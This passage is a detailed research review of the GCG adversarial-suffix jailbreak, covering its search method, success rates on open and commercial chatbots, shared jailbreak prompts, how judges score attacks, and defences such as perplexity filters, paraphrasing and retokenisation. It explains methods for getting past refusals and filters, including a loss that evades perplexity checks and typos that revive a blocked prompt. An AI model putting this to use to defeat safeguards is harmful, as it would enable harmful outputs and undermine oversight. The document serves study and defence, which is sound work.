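GCG combined existing techniques. HotFlip, a method from 2017, chose substitutions using the gradient alone. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added exact scoring of the candidates the gradient suggested, in order to study what language models know without further training rather than to attack them. It searched for words that, when added to a film review, would make a model fill in a blank with a token showing whether the review was favourable. One model, BERT, classified 82.3 per cent of reviews correctly with these words and 63.2 per cent with a prompt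 that a person had written. The words were mostly nonsense, and the same ones were used for every review, so a universal gibberish prompt already existed three years before GCG.

AutoPrompt chooses a position first and compares swaps only there. In the toy case, if it chose the first word, it would pick lamp, with a loss of 3.00. GCG compares swaps from all positions in the same round, so it finds river. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of network runs per round and found that comparing swaps from all positions, a seemingly minor difference, had a large effect.

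To find a universal suffix, GCG adds up the losses for several requests and looks for token swaps that lower the total. It can also add up losses across several models if they share a vocabulary.

### AdvBench and the first results

Zou and colleagues built their own test set, AdvBench, because existing benchmarks tested whether a model could be fooled on a specific task, such as judging the sentiment of a text. AdvBench has two lists of about 500 items each. The first contains harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long, and an attack succeeds if the model outputs the string exactly. The second contains instructions, such as requests for help with a crime, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry them out.

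Zou et al. ran GCG on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-Chat 7B and compared it with AutoPrompt and with GBDA and PEZ, two methods that optimize continuous values and convert the result into tokens. In the tests on individual strings and requests, they searched for a separate input for each of the first 100 items in each list. In the universal test, they optimized one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. The table gives success rates in per cent.

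| Model and method | Exact string | One request, own suffix | One suffix, the 25 fitted requests | Same suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B, PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
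| Llama 2-Chat 7B, GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

In the main result, a single suffix fitted to 25 harmful requests made Llama 2-Chat comply with 84 of 100 other harmful requests not used in the search. The model had gone through extensive safety training, which Meta described in July 2023. A suffix found with AutoPrompt worked on 35 of the same 100 requests.

AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, did as well as GCG on Vicuna, so Vicuna's failure owes little to GCG's improved search and more to the attack's objective. In June, Carlini and colleagues had used ARCA to try to make Vicuna produce a particular toxic word, and it rarely succeeded. AutoPrompt almost always succeeded when the target was agreement to a request. The two experiments differ in other ways, and GBDA did badly in both, so a good objective was not sufficient by itself. But Carlini and colleagues appear to have been looking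 for something harder than an attacker needs.

The Llama 2 row also has an odd result that the paper does not explain. Suffixes fitted separately to each request worked on 56 per cent of requests, but a single suffix fitted to 25 requests at once worked on 84 per cent of new ones. If one suffix can work on that many requests, GCG, too, missed working suffixes in many of the individual searches. The 56 per cent figure is therefore better read as a lower limit on Llama 2-Chat's vulnerability.

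The exact-string test measures how far an attacker can control the model's output. The attacker wrote the entire user message, and GCG produced the target string in 88 per cent of attempts with Vicuna and 57 per cent with Llama 2-Chat, though the paper's running text gives 55 for the latter. Somebody who already has a harmful text gains nothing by making a chatbot repeat it. Such control would matter more in a situation Carlini and colleagues describe, where an honest user's assistant reads an email that a third party wrote to hijack it. That attacker would want the assistant to output a specific command, but would control less of the input than Zou and colleagues did.

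### Later measurements with other requests and judges

A hundred requests give a fairly rough estimate, with an uncertainty of about seven points either way if the true rate is close to 84 per cent. The estimate also covers only one suffix from one search. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines 1,200 suffixes, each fitted by GCG to a single AdvBench request on Google's small Gemma 2 model. Their strength differed widely. Most also worked on some other requests, but a suffix had to succeed on only 2 per cent of the requests tested to be counted.

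Some of the 100 new requests were also probably rewordings of some of the 25 used for fitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that several dozen AdvBench items amount to asking how to build a bomb. Another item asks for a music video, which a text model cannot make. Much of AdvBench also asks for things that are easy to find. One of the researchers behind *HarmBench* spent ten minutes on Google trying to answer 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and could answer half of them.

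Results for GCG on Llama 2-Chat 7B have since ranged from 84 per cent down to 4.

| Experiment | Requests | How success was decided | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, one universal suffix | 100 new AdvBench requests | A reasonable attempt, with some human judgement | 84% |
| Zou and colleagues, a suffix per request | 100 AdvBench requests | The same | 56% |
| *HarmBench* | Its own, broader set | A fine-tuned classifier, checked against hand-labelled replies | 31.8% |
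| Wan and colleagues, much smaller search | All 520 AdvBench requests | One person's labels | 4.2% |

The 4.2 per cent figure comes from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges that gave GCG far less computation than the original experiments had. A shorter search finds fewer suffixes, so the figure is little evidence of what an attacker with more computing time could do. *HarmBench* reported that generating one GCG test case on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on a data-centre chip, but still rated GCG the most effective attack on models as resistant as Llama 2. It also found that when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, the length of the reply being judged could by itself shift a success rate by up to 30 per cent.

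Wan and colleagues used eight automatic judges to score the same replies from Llama 2-Chat and a Llama 3 model, and the resulting success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. Two of the judges ranked the models' vulnerability in opposite orders, while the human labels showed hardly any difference between the models. Much of the disagreement came from requests for fake news, where a judge has to decide whether an obviously absurd story counts as harmful. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point more than a ground truth.

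When an attack often gets past the refusal, its measured success rate depends more on the choice of judge. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG with a reduced budget on newer open models. On Alibaba's half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 93.3 per cent of replies contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged only 62.6 per cent harmful. On a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the figures were 68.7 and 39.9 per cent. GPT-4o's judgments may also be unreliable, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit in which leading automatic judges did no better than chance, on average, on replies to adversarial inputs.

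On OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, GPT-OSS-20B, GCG succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but their three models came from three developers with different training, and *HarmBench* had found no effect of size within a model family. They also used a reduced search, so the low rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model, as with ARCA's 8 per cent on Vicuna.

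### Suffixes that partly make sense

Zou and colleagues were surprised to find that some of their suffixes had a discernible meaning, unlike the noise that fools image classifiers. One contained a phrase asking the model to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" with it, which is close to the behavior the search optimized for. The search had started from an arbitrary string and was not instructed to write English. Another suffix contained a colon and a few words about grammar, with no obvious connection to the target. They reported anecdotally that suffixes optimized on more requests and more models were more likely to contain such phrases.

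The readable phrase suggests that GCG sometimes finds a form of Wei and colleagues' prefix injection by producing an instruction about how to begin the response. This would also explain why such a suffix works on many requests, since the instruction doesn't depend on the topic. But reading a suffix doesn't show which of its tokens make it effective. Finding out would require removing or replacing the readable words, and Zou and colleagues offered the examples only as a point of interest.

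There is also some evidence that suffixes affect what the model writes after its opening words, although the loss used to find them did not measure this. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* combined suffixes with prefilling, where the attacker supplies the first words of the reply. GCG suffixes raised the success of prefilling more than random suffixes did. If they only made the model agree, they would have added nothing, because the prefilled words already expressed agreement.

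### What success with the weights shows about a model in use

White-box attacks produced a single string that defeats most of Llama 2-Chat's refusals, although hardly any user would ever type it. The developers' tests had not shown whether such a string existed.

Computing the gradients for the attack requires the model's weights. A suffix adds very little for an attacker who has the weights of a model such as Llama 2-Chat, because they can get harmful text from it in simpler ways, by writing the first words of the reply themselves or by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing.

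Suffixes are more worrying when a company offers an open model through its own website. Users there control only their messages, so they cannot prefill a reply or change the weights. But an attacker can download the same model, find a suffix that works on it and paste that suffix into the website. The white-box results apply almost directly to this case. However, Zou and colleagues used each model's default chat template, whereas a company may add its own system message, fine-tune the model further or filter inputs and outputs. Any of these changes could stop a particular suffix from working. The attacker could then search again using a closer imitation of the company's set-up, though without knowing exactly what that set-up is.

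The success rates are less informative about how much harm would follow. An answer counted as a success if it was a reasonable attempt, and *HarmBench* likewise accepts computer code that doesn't work, because it is meant to measure a model's safeguards separately from its abilities. A small model that agrees to help with a crime may help badly. Carlini and colleagues noticed this in their work with altered images, when a model agreed to explain how to get away with murder and suggested finding out where the victim lived.

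White-box results on Vicuna or Llama 2 are not direct evidence about a closed model such as ChatGPT, because nobody outside OpenAI could compute its gradients. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on open models and then tried them on ChatGPT, where some of them worked.

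## Tests on deployed chatbots, and what repeat measurements found

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zou and colleagues had broken Meta's open model and were discussing the result when one of them, Zifan Wang, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. They had not set out to target commercial chatbots and were surprised that the attack worked.

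### Suffixes from open models on commercial ones

For the full test, Zou and colleagues prepared three suffixes. Two came from separate searches against both a small and a larger version of Vicuna. The third came from a search that added two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They tested the suffixes on 388 harmful requests that they had not used in the searches. The table gives the percentage of requests with which each commercial model complied. "Claude 1" is the model that Anthropic listed as claude-instant-1.

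| What the user sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The request, with "Sure, here's" added | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
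| At least one of these four suffixes worked | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The figures people usually quote, in the last row, assume an attacker who tries up to four suffixes on each request and can tell when one has worked. No single suffix got GPT-4 to comply with more than 34.5 per cent of the requests. The PaLM-2 test favoured the attacker even more, because each prompt got eight replies, which gave up to 32 chances per request, compared with four on GPT-4.

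Joining the suffixes nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification.

The GPT-4 column also shows that the suffixes mostly succeeded on the same requests. If the better Vicuna suffix, the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix and the joined one had succeeded independently, the chance that at least one worked would have been $1-0.655\times0.709\times0.758$, or about 65 per cent. The measured rate was 46.9 per cent, even with a fourth suffix included, so some requests were evidently much easier to get past GPT-4 than others.

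Zou and colleagues give other figures for the GPT models elsewhere in the paper and do not explain the differences. In the introduction, they give "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the overview of results, they give 87.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 per cent for GPT-4, and attribute these figures to suffixes fitted on Vicuna alone. In the table, those suffixes reach only about 34 per cent on either model. The table is the safer source because it separates the conditions.

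One member of the team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. Claude 2 complied with only eight of the 388 requests under the automatic attack, but the team got a harmful answer from it by playing a word game first. This last result is anecdotal, and it mixes the suffix with the kind of hand-designed attack that Wei and colleagues had studied.

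### Why a suffix might transfer

Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on ChatGPT's replies, so it is a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image models had already shown that attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between models trained independently. Zou and colleagues thought this might explain why GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable of the five. They were also cautious about the apparent progress in newer models, because GPT-4 and Claude 2 might have resisted mainly because they were less like Vicuna, rather than because of their safety training. They proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4, building suffixes on those, and seeing whether the success rates rose.

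The copying explanation predicts that suffixes fitted on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs should work especially well on Claude. One result comes close to testing this. These suffixes had a higher average success rate across a group of black-box models than suffixes from other sources, but the average doesn't show whether they worked especially well on Claude.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, since the Vicuna suffixes also worked on about a third of requests to Google's PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used GPT-2 to build three-token prompts for producing toxic text. About half of those prompts also worked on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model.

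In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter said his team did not know why the attacks transferred between models. He rejected similar network architecture as the reason and thought shared pretraining data was the most likely one. The idea comes from work on image models, which learn patterns that mean nothing to people but help prediction. Two networks trained on much the same web text might learn the same meaningless patterns, so a suffix that exploits them in one network would also work on the other. Nobody had tested this for suffixes, and Kolter's team had not searched training data for text resembling the strings they found.

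Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what a successful suffix does inside the network. For each of four small open models, including Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. Their analysis uses a model's refusal direction, which is its average internal activity on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activity makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less.

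Let $v$ be the refusal direction, $a$ the activity after a harmful request, and $a'$ the activity after the same request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues define the suffix's push as

$$\langle a,v\rangle-\langle a',v\rangle$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, let $v=(1,0)$ be the refusal direction, and let $a=(5,1)$ and $a'=(1,4)$ be the model's activations without and with the suffix. The suffix moves the activation back by 4 along the refusal direction and by 3 in a direction unrelated to refusal. Suffixes that pushed activations further back along the refusal direction transferred more often. Movement in unrelated directions mattered less, and how much it mattered depended on the model. Requests whose activations pointed only weakly along the refusal direction to begin with were easier to jailbreak, which would explain why several suffixes succeed on the same requests.

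Similarity in meaning between two requests accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in whether a suffix fitted to one worked on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they had been fitted to but worked on others.

Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes fitted on a Llama 3.2 model, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. So transfer depends on the target model's own resistance as well as its resemblance to the source model. The analysis explains which suffixes transfer, but not why the same odd string should push two separately trained networks away from refusal. It covers only models with published weights, so it can't confirm that GPT-4 failed in the same way.

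### Disclosure and the companies' replies

Zou and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic shortly before publishing. Metz (2023) reported the attack in the *New York Times* on the day the paper came out and wrote that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had heard about the methods earlier that week. The researchers published some of their suffixes and held back others.

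OpenAI's spokeswoman told Metz that the company was working to make its models more robust against adversarial attacks, and Google's spokesman said that it would keep improving Bard's guardrails. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said, "There is more work to be done." None of the three claimed to have a general remedy. Somesh Jha, a security researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google, called the paper "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its guardrails. Metz also connected the attack with Meta's decision to release its models openly. Critics feared that open release would spread powerful AI with few controls, and the attack gave them a new argument because suffixes built on open models worked on closed ones. Meta argued that open release would speed up progress and help people understand the risks.

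Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, said in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement that the direct harm from getting a chatbot to produce objectionable text might not be especially severe. He worried about autonomous systems that would run on such models without human supervision, and said that "we simply don't have a convincing way to stop this from happening".

Zou and colleagues expected their published examples to stop working soon. More than four months later, Kolter pasted a suffix into ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, in front of an audience. It gave him instructions for hotwiring a car and a warning that this is illegal. He said he had no idea whether the instructions were correct. As far as he knew, the companies had done little beyond blocking the exact string that appeared in the press.

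About two months before the talk, the attacks stopped working on ChatGPT for a while, and the chatbot would begin an answer and then withdraw it. Kolter guessed that OpenAI had added a moderation model and later removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, but he could not confirm this. He also thought Anthropic had extended Claude 2's protection to Claude 1, which had become much harder to attack automatically, though his team could still break it with some manual work.

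### Jailbreak prompts in circulation

Most people who jailbroke chatbots in 2023 used prompts written by other users. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreak prompts, shared by 803 user accounts. Most of the accounts, 632, shared only one, while 28 refined their prompts over more than 100 days. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on websites that collect prompts. Some Discord users asked others not to repost a prompt in public, so that the companies would not notice it, and one family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

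The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Shen and colleagues sorted the major jailbreak prompts into 11 families and chose five from each. They used 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy forbade, and asked six models each question five times with each prompt. On both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the average prompt succeeded 68.5 per cent of the time, and the best one more than 99 per cent.

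Without any jailbreak, GPT-3.5 already answered 41 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 answered 44 per cent. Most of these answers were in areas such as political campaigning and legal advice, which the policy restricted but the models readily discussed. The effect of a jailbreak is clearer for questions about illegal activity. GPT-3.5 answered 5 per cent of them when asked directly, 52 per cent with an average jailbreak prompt, and all of them with the best one.

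The success rates are at least as high as those of Zou and colleagues' suffixes on the same two models, although the questions and scoring differ. The attackers did not need the models' weights or gradients. For ordinary ChatGPT users in 2023, the practical threat came from prompts anyone could copy. Suffixes were more worrying for the future, because a program can produce new ones as fast as a company blocks old ones.

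### The same tests, months later

OpenAI updated its models without explaining what had changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured the effect in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by giving the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. (James Zou of Stanford had no part in the suffix paper.) One set had 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot should not answer directly. The researchers asked each question plainly and again inside the jailbreak prompt with the most votes on a popular website, and labelled every reply by hand.

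| Direct answers, per cent | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100 | 96 |

GPT-4 had become much harder to jailbreak with this prompt in three months, while GPT-3.5 had barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4. Their other tests show that the June version of GPT-4 also followed harmless instructions less well. When they told it to answer yes or no in square brackets, it complied with 99.5 per cent of queries in March and 0.5 per cent in June, partly because it had begun to capitalise the answer. The share of opinion survey questions it would answer fell from 97.6 to 22.1 per cent. The jailbreak tells the model to play an amoral character, so a model that follows instructions less faithfully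 and declines more questions in general might resist it without any training against jailbreaks. A stronger safety layer and these broader changes may both have contributed.

This drift probably explains some of the gap between the success rates Wei and colleagues got on GPT-4 that spring and the lower ones Souly and colleagues got on the June version. The results in Zou and colleagues' table are for the March version.

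The larger change to GPT-3.5 came in November. Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three dated versions of the model, using the 55 prompts from the major families and 129 drawn at random from the rest.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Average of 55 major prompts | Best of the 55 | Average of 129 other prompts | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
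| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

In November, the average jailbreak prompt worked less well than asking the question without one. Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as the sum of one and one, inside jailbreak prompts that had stopped working, and the model refused those too. It was reacting to the jailbreak prompt and ignoring the question. The success rate for questions asked without a jailbreak had not changed, so the update had not made the model more careful about the subjects themselves.

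The protection was also fragile. Shen and colleagues raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent by adding typos to a tenth of its words. Three of the less common prompts still worked more than 80 per cent of the time unaltered.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) continued the measurements into 2024 by repeating a set of black-box attacks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, every attack became less effective except PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. This is consistent with OpenAI mostly training against prompts it had already seen, since PAIR writes new ones each time. Results on GPT-4 were more stable, perhaps because the service used the June 2023 version at the time of the study and so changed little.

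### How matching refusal phrases overcounts

Phrase matching counts every reply as a success unless it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Shen and colleagues count a reply as a success only if it answers the question. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed and adds a suffix. A reply that contains no stock phrase but doesn't explain how to get in would count as a success under phrase matching, but not under Shen and colleagues' rule.

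| Reply | Number | Success by phrase matching? | Success by Shen and colleagues' rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and declines | 4 | No | No |
| "That would be burglary, so no" | 1 | Yes | No |
| Asks what the odd text at the end means | 1 | Yes | No |
| Gives a short history of padlocks | 2 | Yes | No |
| Gives usable steps | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm sorry you're locked out", then usable steps | 1 | No | Yes |

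Phrase matching gives a success rate of 50 per cent, and the stricter rule gives 20 per cent. The phrase list makes errors in both directions, but more of them are false successes because a reply can be useless without containing an apology. Suffixes make this worse because gibberish can confuse the model. Shen and colleagues give the example of a reply that explains what a botnet is when asked how to build one. A phrase list would count that reply as a success.

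It is hard to know how much this affected the table of commercial models. Zou and colleagues allowed for human judgement of whether an attack had succeeded, but *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) describes their criterion as a "brittle" string match. Zou and colleagues noted that clarification requests lowered their score on GPT-4, which suggests that at least some replies without a refusal counted as failed attacks.

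### Repeating the transfer experiment

Meade and colleagues repeated the transfer experiment on open models, including several trained with RLHF or a related method. They built three suffixes on each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models and tried them on 13 models. They replaced phrase matching with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels replies as harmful or harmless, and subtracted the rate of harmful replies without the suffix. The same subtraction would lower Zou and colleagues' 46.9 per cent on GPT-4 to 38.9.

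Suffixes transferred inconsistently between models. Some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco, but the average gain was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat, Google's Gemma and Starling, whose developers had all trained them with human or AI preferences. Suffixes built directly on the 7- or 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat did not carry over to the other. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They gave these commercial results little weight because OpenAI might have patched the models and nobody outside the company knew what filters it used with them.

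Meade and colleagues even struggled to attack some models with full access to the weights. Suffixes built on Llama 2-Chat 13B raised its harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three suffixes built on the 7B and 13B models together produced no harmful replies from either. Zou and colleagues, by contrast, reported a harmful-reply rate of 84 per cent for one suffix on the 7B model. The studies differ in ways that could matter. Meade and colleagues chose a more varied set of AdvBench requests and stopped each search after 24 hours, when many had not yet succeeded. They also cut replies off at 64 tokens, which could hide a harmful answer that was slow to start.

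The claim in the title "Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal" depends on what "universal" means. Meade and colleagues call transfer consistent if a suffix works on a majority of other models, and the search reliable if most runs find a good suffix. GCG met neither standard. These are fair standards for a claim about the method, but an attacker can run the search many times and needs only one string that works on one target. Meade and colleagues don't rule out that such suffixes exist. Their result shows that the rates in the 2023 paper describe particular suffixes and models and shouldn't be read as a general property of chatbots.

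Meade and colleagues also found that robustness to GCG differed sharply between kinds of safety training. They made a model called DistilLlama2 by fine-tuning the Llama 2 base model on user conversations and on replies from Llama 2-Chat. On five sets of harmful requests, it gave harmful replies only 0.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with none for Llama 2-Chat. But GCG broke it within the first few steps of the search, as it did other models that had learnt refusal from demonstrations alone. Meade and colleagues attribute this to the lack of preference training, and they may be right. The comparison can't isolate that cause, though, because Meta gave Llama 2-Chat far more safety data of every kind, including prompts from several rounds of red teaming.

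This also matters for the ChatGPT results, because Vicuna had learnt to refuse in the same way, by copying, which made it an easy model to search against. An attacker can find suffixes quickly on an easy model, but Ball and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 suggests that these may transfer less well to a resistant one.

### Models of 2025

The most recent transfer figures are much lower. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against seven other models. The attack was prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The suffixes succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time when fitted to many tasks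 at once and 1.9 per cent when fitted to one.

Larger Qwen3 models remained vulnerable to suffixes that had already worked on the small model. These suffixes transferred in roughly 25 to 36 per cent of cases, and slightly less often to the 235-billion-parameter version that reasons at length before answering. The rates exclude suffixes that failed on the small model, so they overstate an attacker's chance of success with a fresh attempt. Still, the pattern is consistent with what Zou and colleagues suspected in 2023, that suffixes transfer best between closely related models.

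Prompt injection tests whether an agent keeps to its user's task, not whether it refuses harmful requests, so an agent that ignores a stranger's instruction to forward a file might still answer a harmful question from its user. Copying a suffix from a four-billion-parameter model is also one of the easiest attacks, and developers have known about GCG since 2023, so the low success rates are weak evidence of resistance to stronger attacks.

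## Experiments with defences against suffixes

Developers can try to stop adversarial suffixes by screening messages before the model receives them, altering messages so that the suffixes stop working, or training the model to refuse despite them. Neel Jain, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested simple versions of all three in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, within about two months of Zou and colleagues' paper. Most messages aren't attacks, so each defence needs to be tested for both how often suffixes still work and how much worse it makes the chatbot for other users.

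### Perplexity filters

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, and a language model can measure this from the probabilities it gives to the tokens. The perplexity of a text $x$ of $t$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right]$$

If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

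Suppose a request has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and an attacker adds a suffix of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001. The request has a perplexity of 10 and the suffix 10,000. The whole message has a perplexity of $\sqrt{10\times 10{,}000}$, or about 316, so a filter that blocks anything above 100 would stop the attack and let the plain request through. But if the same suffix follows 90 tokens of probability 0.1, the message's perplexity is only about 20, below the threshold. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by cutting the message into short chunks and checking each one.

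In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90 per cent had a perplexity above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except some in which the search had left its starting string in place. They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some of which scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores among the ordinary prompts tended to come from single words and short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A single typo can raise perplexity sharply. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity for "This film is good" as 137 and for "This film is goodd" as 1,045, which is just above the threshold that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas.

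Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by training a small classifier on perplexity and length together, since suffix attacks are long and many of the ordinary prompts with high perplexity were very short. On held-out prompts it caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks, but none of 23 human-written jailbreaks, because those read like ordinary text. The test and training suffixes also came from the same version of GCG, and Alon and Kamfonas expected that an attacker who changed the search would find suffixes with lower perplexity.

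Jain and colleagues tested such an attacker. Their filter used the chat model's own probabilities and blocked any message with a higher perplexity than the highest in AdvBench. A windowed version applied the same rule to chunks of ten tokens. Neither let through more than 1 per cent of the standard GCG attacks on five open models. They then changed the loss that the search minimises to

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

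where the first part rewards a compliant opening, as before, and the second rewards low perplexity. With $\alpha=0.1$, the attacks nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. A larger $\alpha$ made the suffixes useless.

The attacker did better with shorter suffixes. Ten-token suffixes got the model to comply 52 per cent of the time and passed the windowed filter 32 per cent of the time. For twenty-token suffixes, the figures were 32 and 17 per cent. If the two outcomes were independent, about one ten-token suffix in six would achieve both, and an attacker who made ten would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one success. So the windowed filter made the attack take several times as much work, a weaker defence than Jain and colleagues' statement that it "succeeds, even in the white-box setting" might suggest.

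The windowed filter also blocked 8.9 per cent of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, a set used to test chat models, and the plain filter blocked 6.3 per cent. If one message in a thousand were an attack, a windowed filter that caught every attack would block about 89 harmless messages for each attack. Jain and colleagues called this untenable, and suggested using the filter only to pick out messages for some milder measure than blocking.

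### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Paraphrasing could be that gentler treatment. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword each message before it reached the chat model, hoping to keep the request and remove the gibberish. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Model | No suffix | With suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 79 | 5 |
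| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing almost completely removed the effect of the suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little with Alpaca, which complied with nearly everything even without the suffix. The small improvement there came from GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to reword a harmful request.

Paraphrasing prompts gave ordinary users worse answers, with AlpacaEval scores falling by about 10 per cent, and by 15 per cent for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered a question instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Paraphrasing should also do little against role play and other jailbreaks that depend on a prompt's meaning, because a faithful paraphrase keeps that meaning.

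An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can look for a text that it will turn into a working suffix. Jain and colleagues showed that this was possible in one example, with Llama 2-Chat as the paraphraser. They used GCG, which needed the paraphraser's weights, to find a string that made the model output all ten tokens of a chosen suffix. They expected the attack to be harder against a secret paraphraser but did not test this.

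Retokenisation keeps the text of a prompt the same but splits it into different tokens. A suffix relies on particular tokens, so splitting them might break it. A tokeniser builds tokens by merging smaller pieces, and BPE-dropout skips a random share of these merges, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". When Jain and colleagues skipped 40 per cent of the merges, the success rate of suffixes fell from 79 to 52 per cent on Vicuna and from 95 to 52 per cent on Guanaco, but rose from 70 to 78 per cent on Falcon.

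Retokenisation also weakened Vicuna's refusals when there was no attack, raising its compliance with harmful requests from 6 to 11 per cent. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse requests in their usual tokenisation and do it less well in an unusual one, which looks like a small case of Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalisation. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54 to 48 per cent. Suffixes of single characters separated by spaces, meant to evade the defence, did no better than the original attack. However, the search that produced them ran without dropout, so it was a weak test of what an attacker could do.

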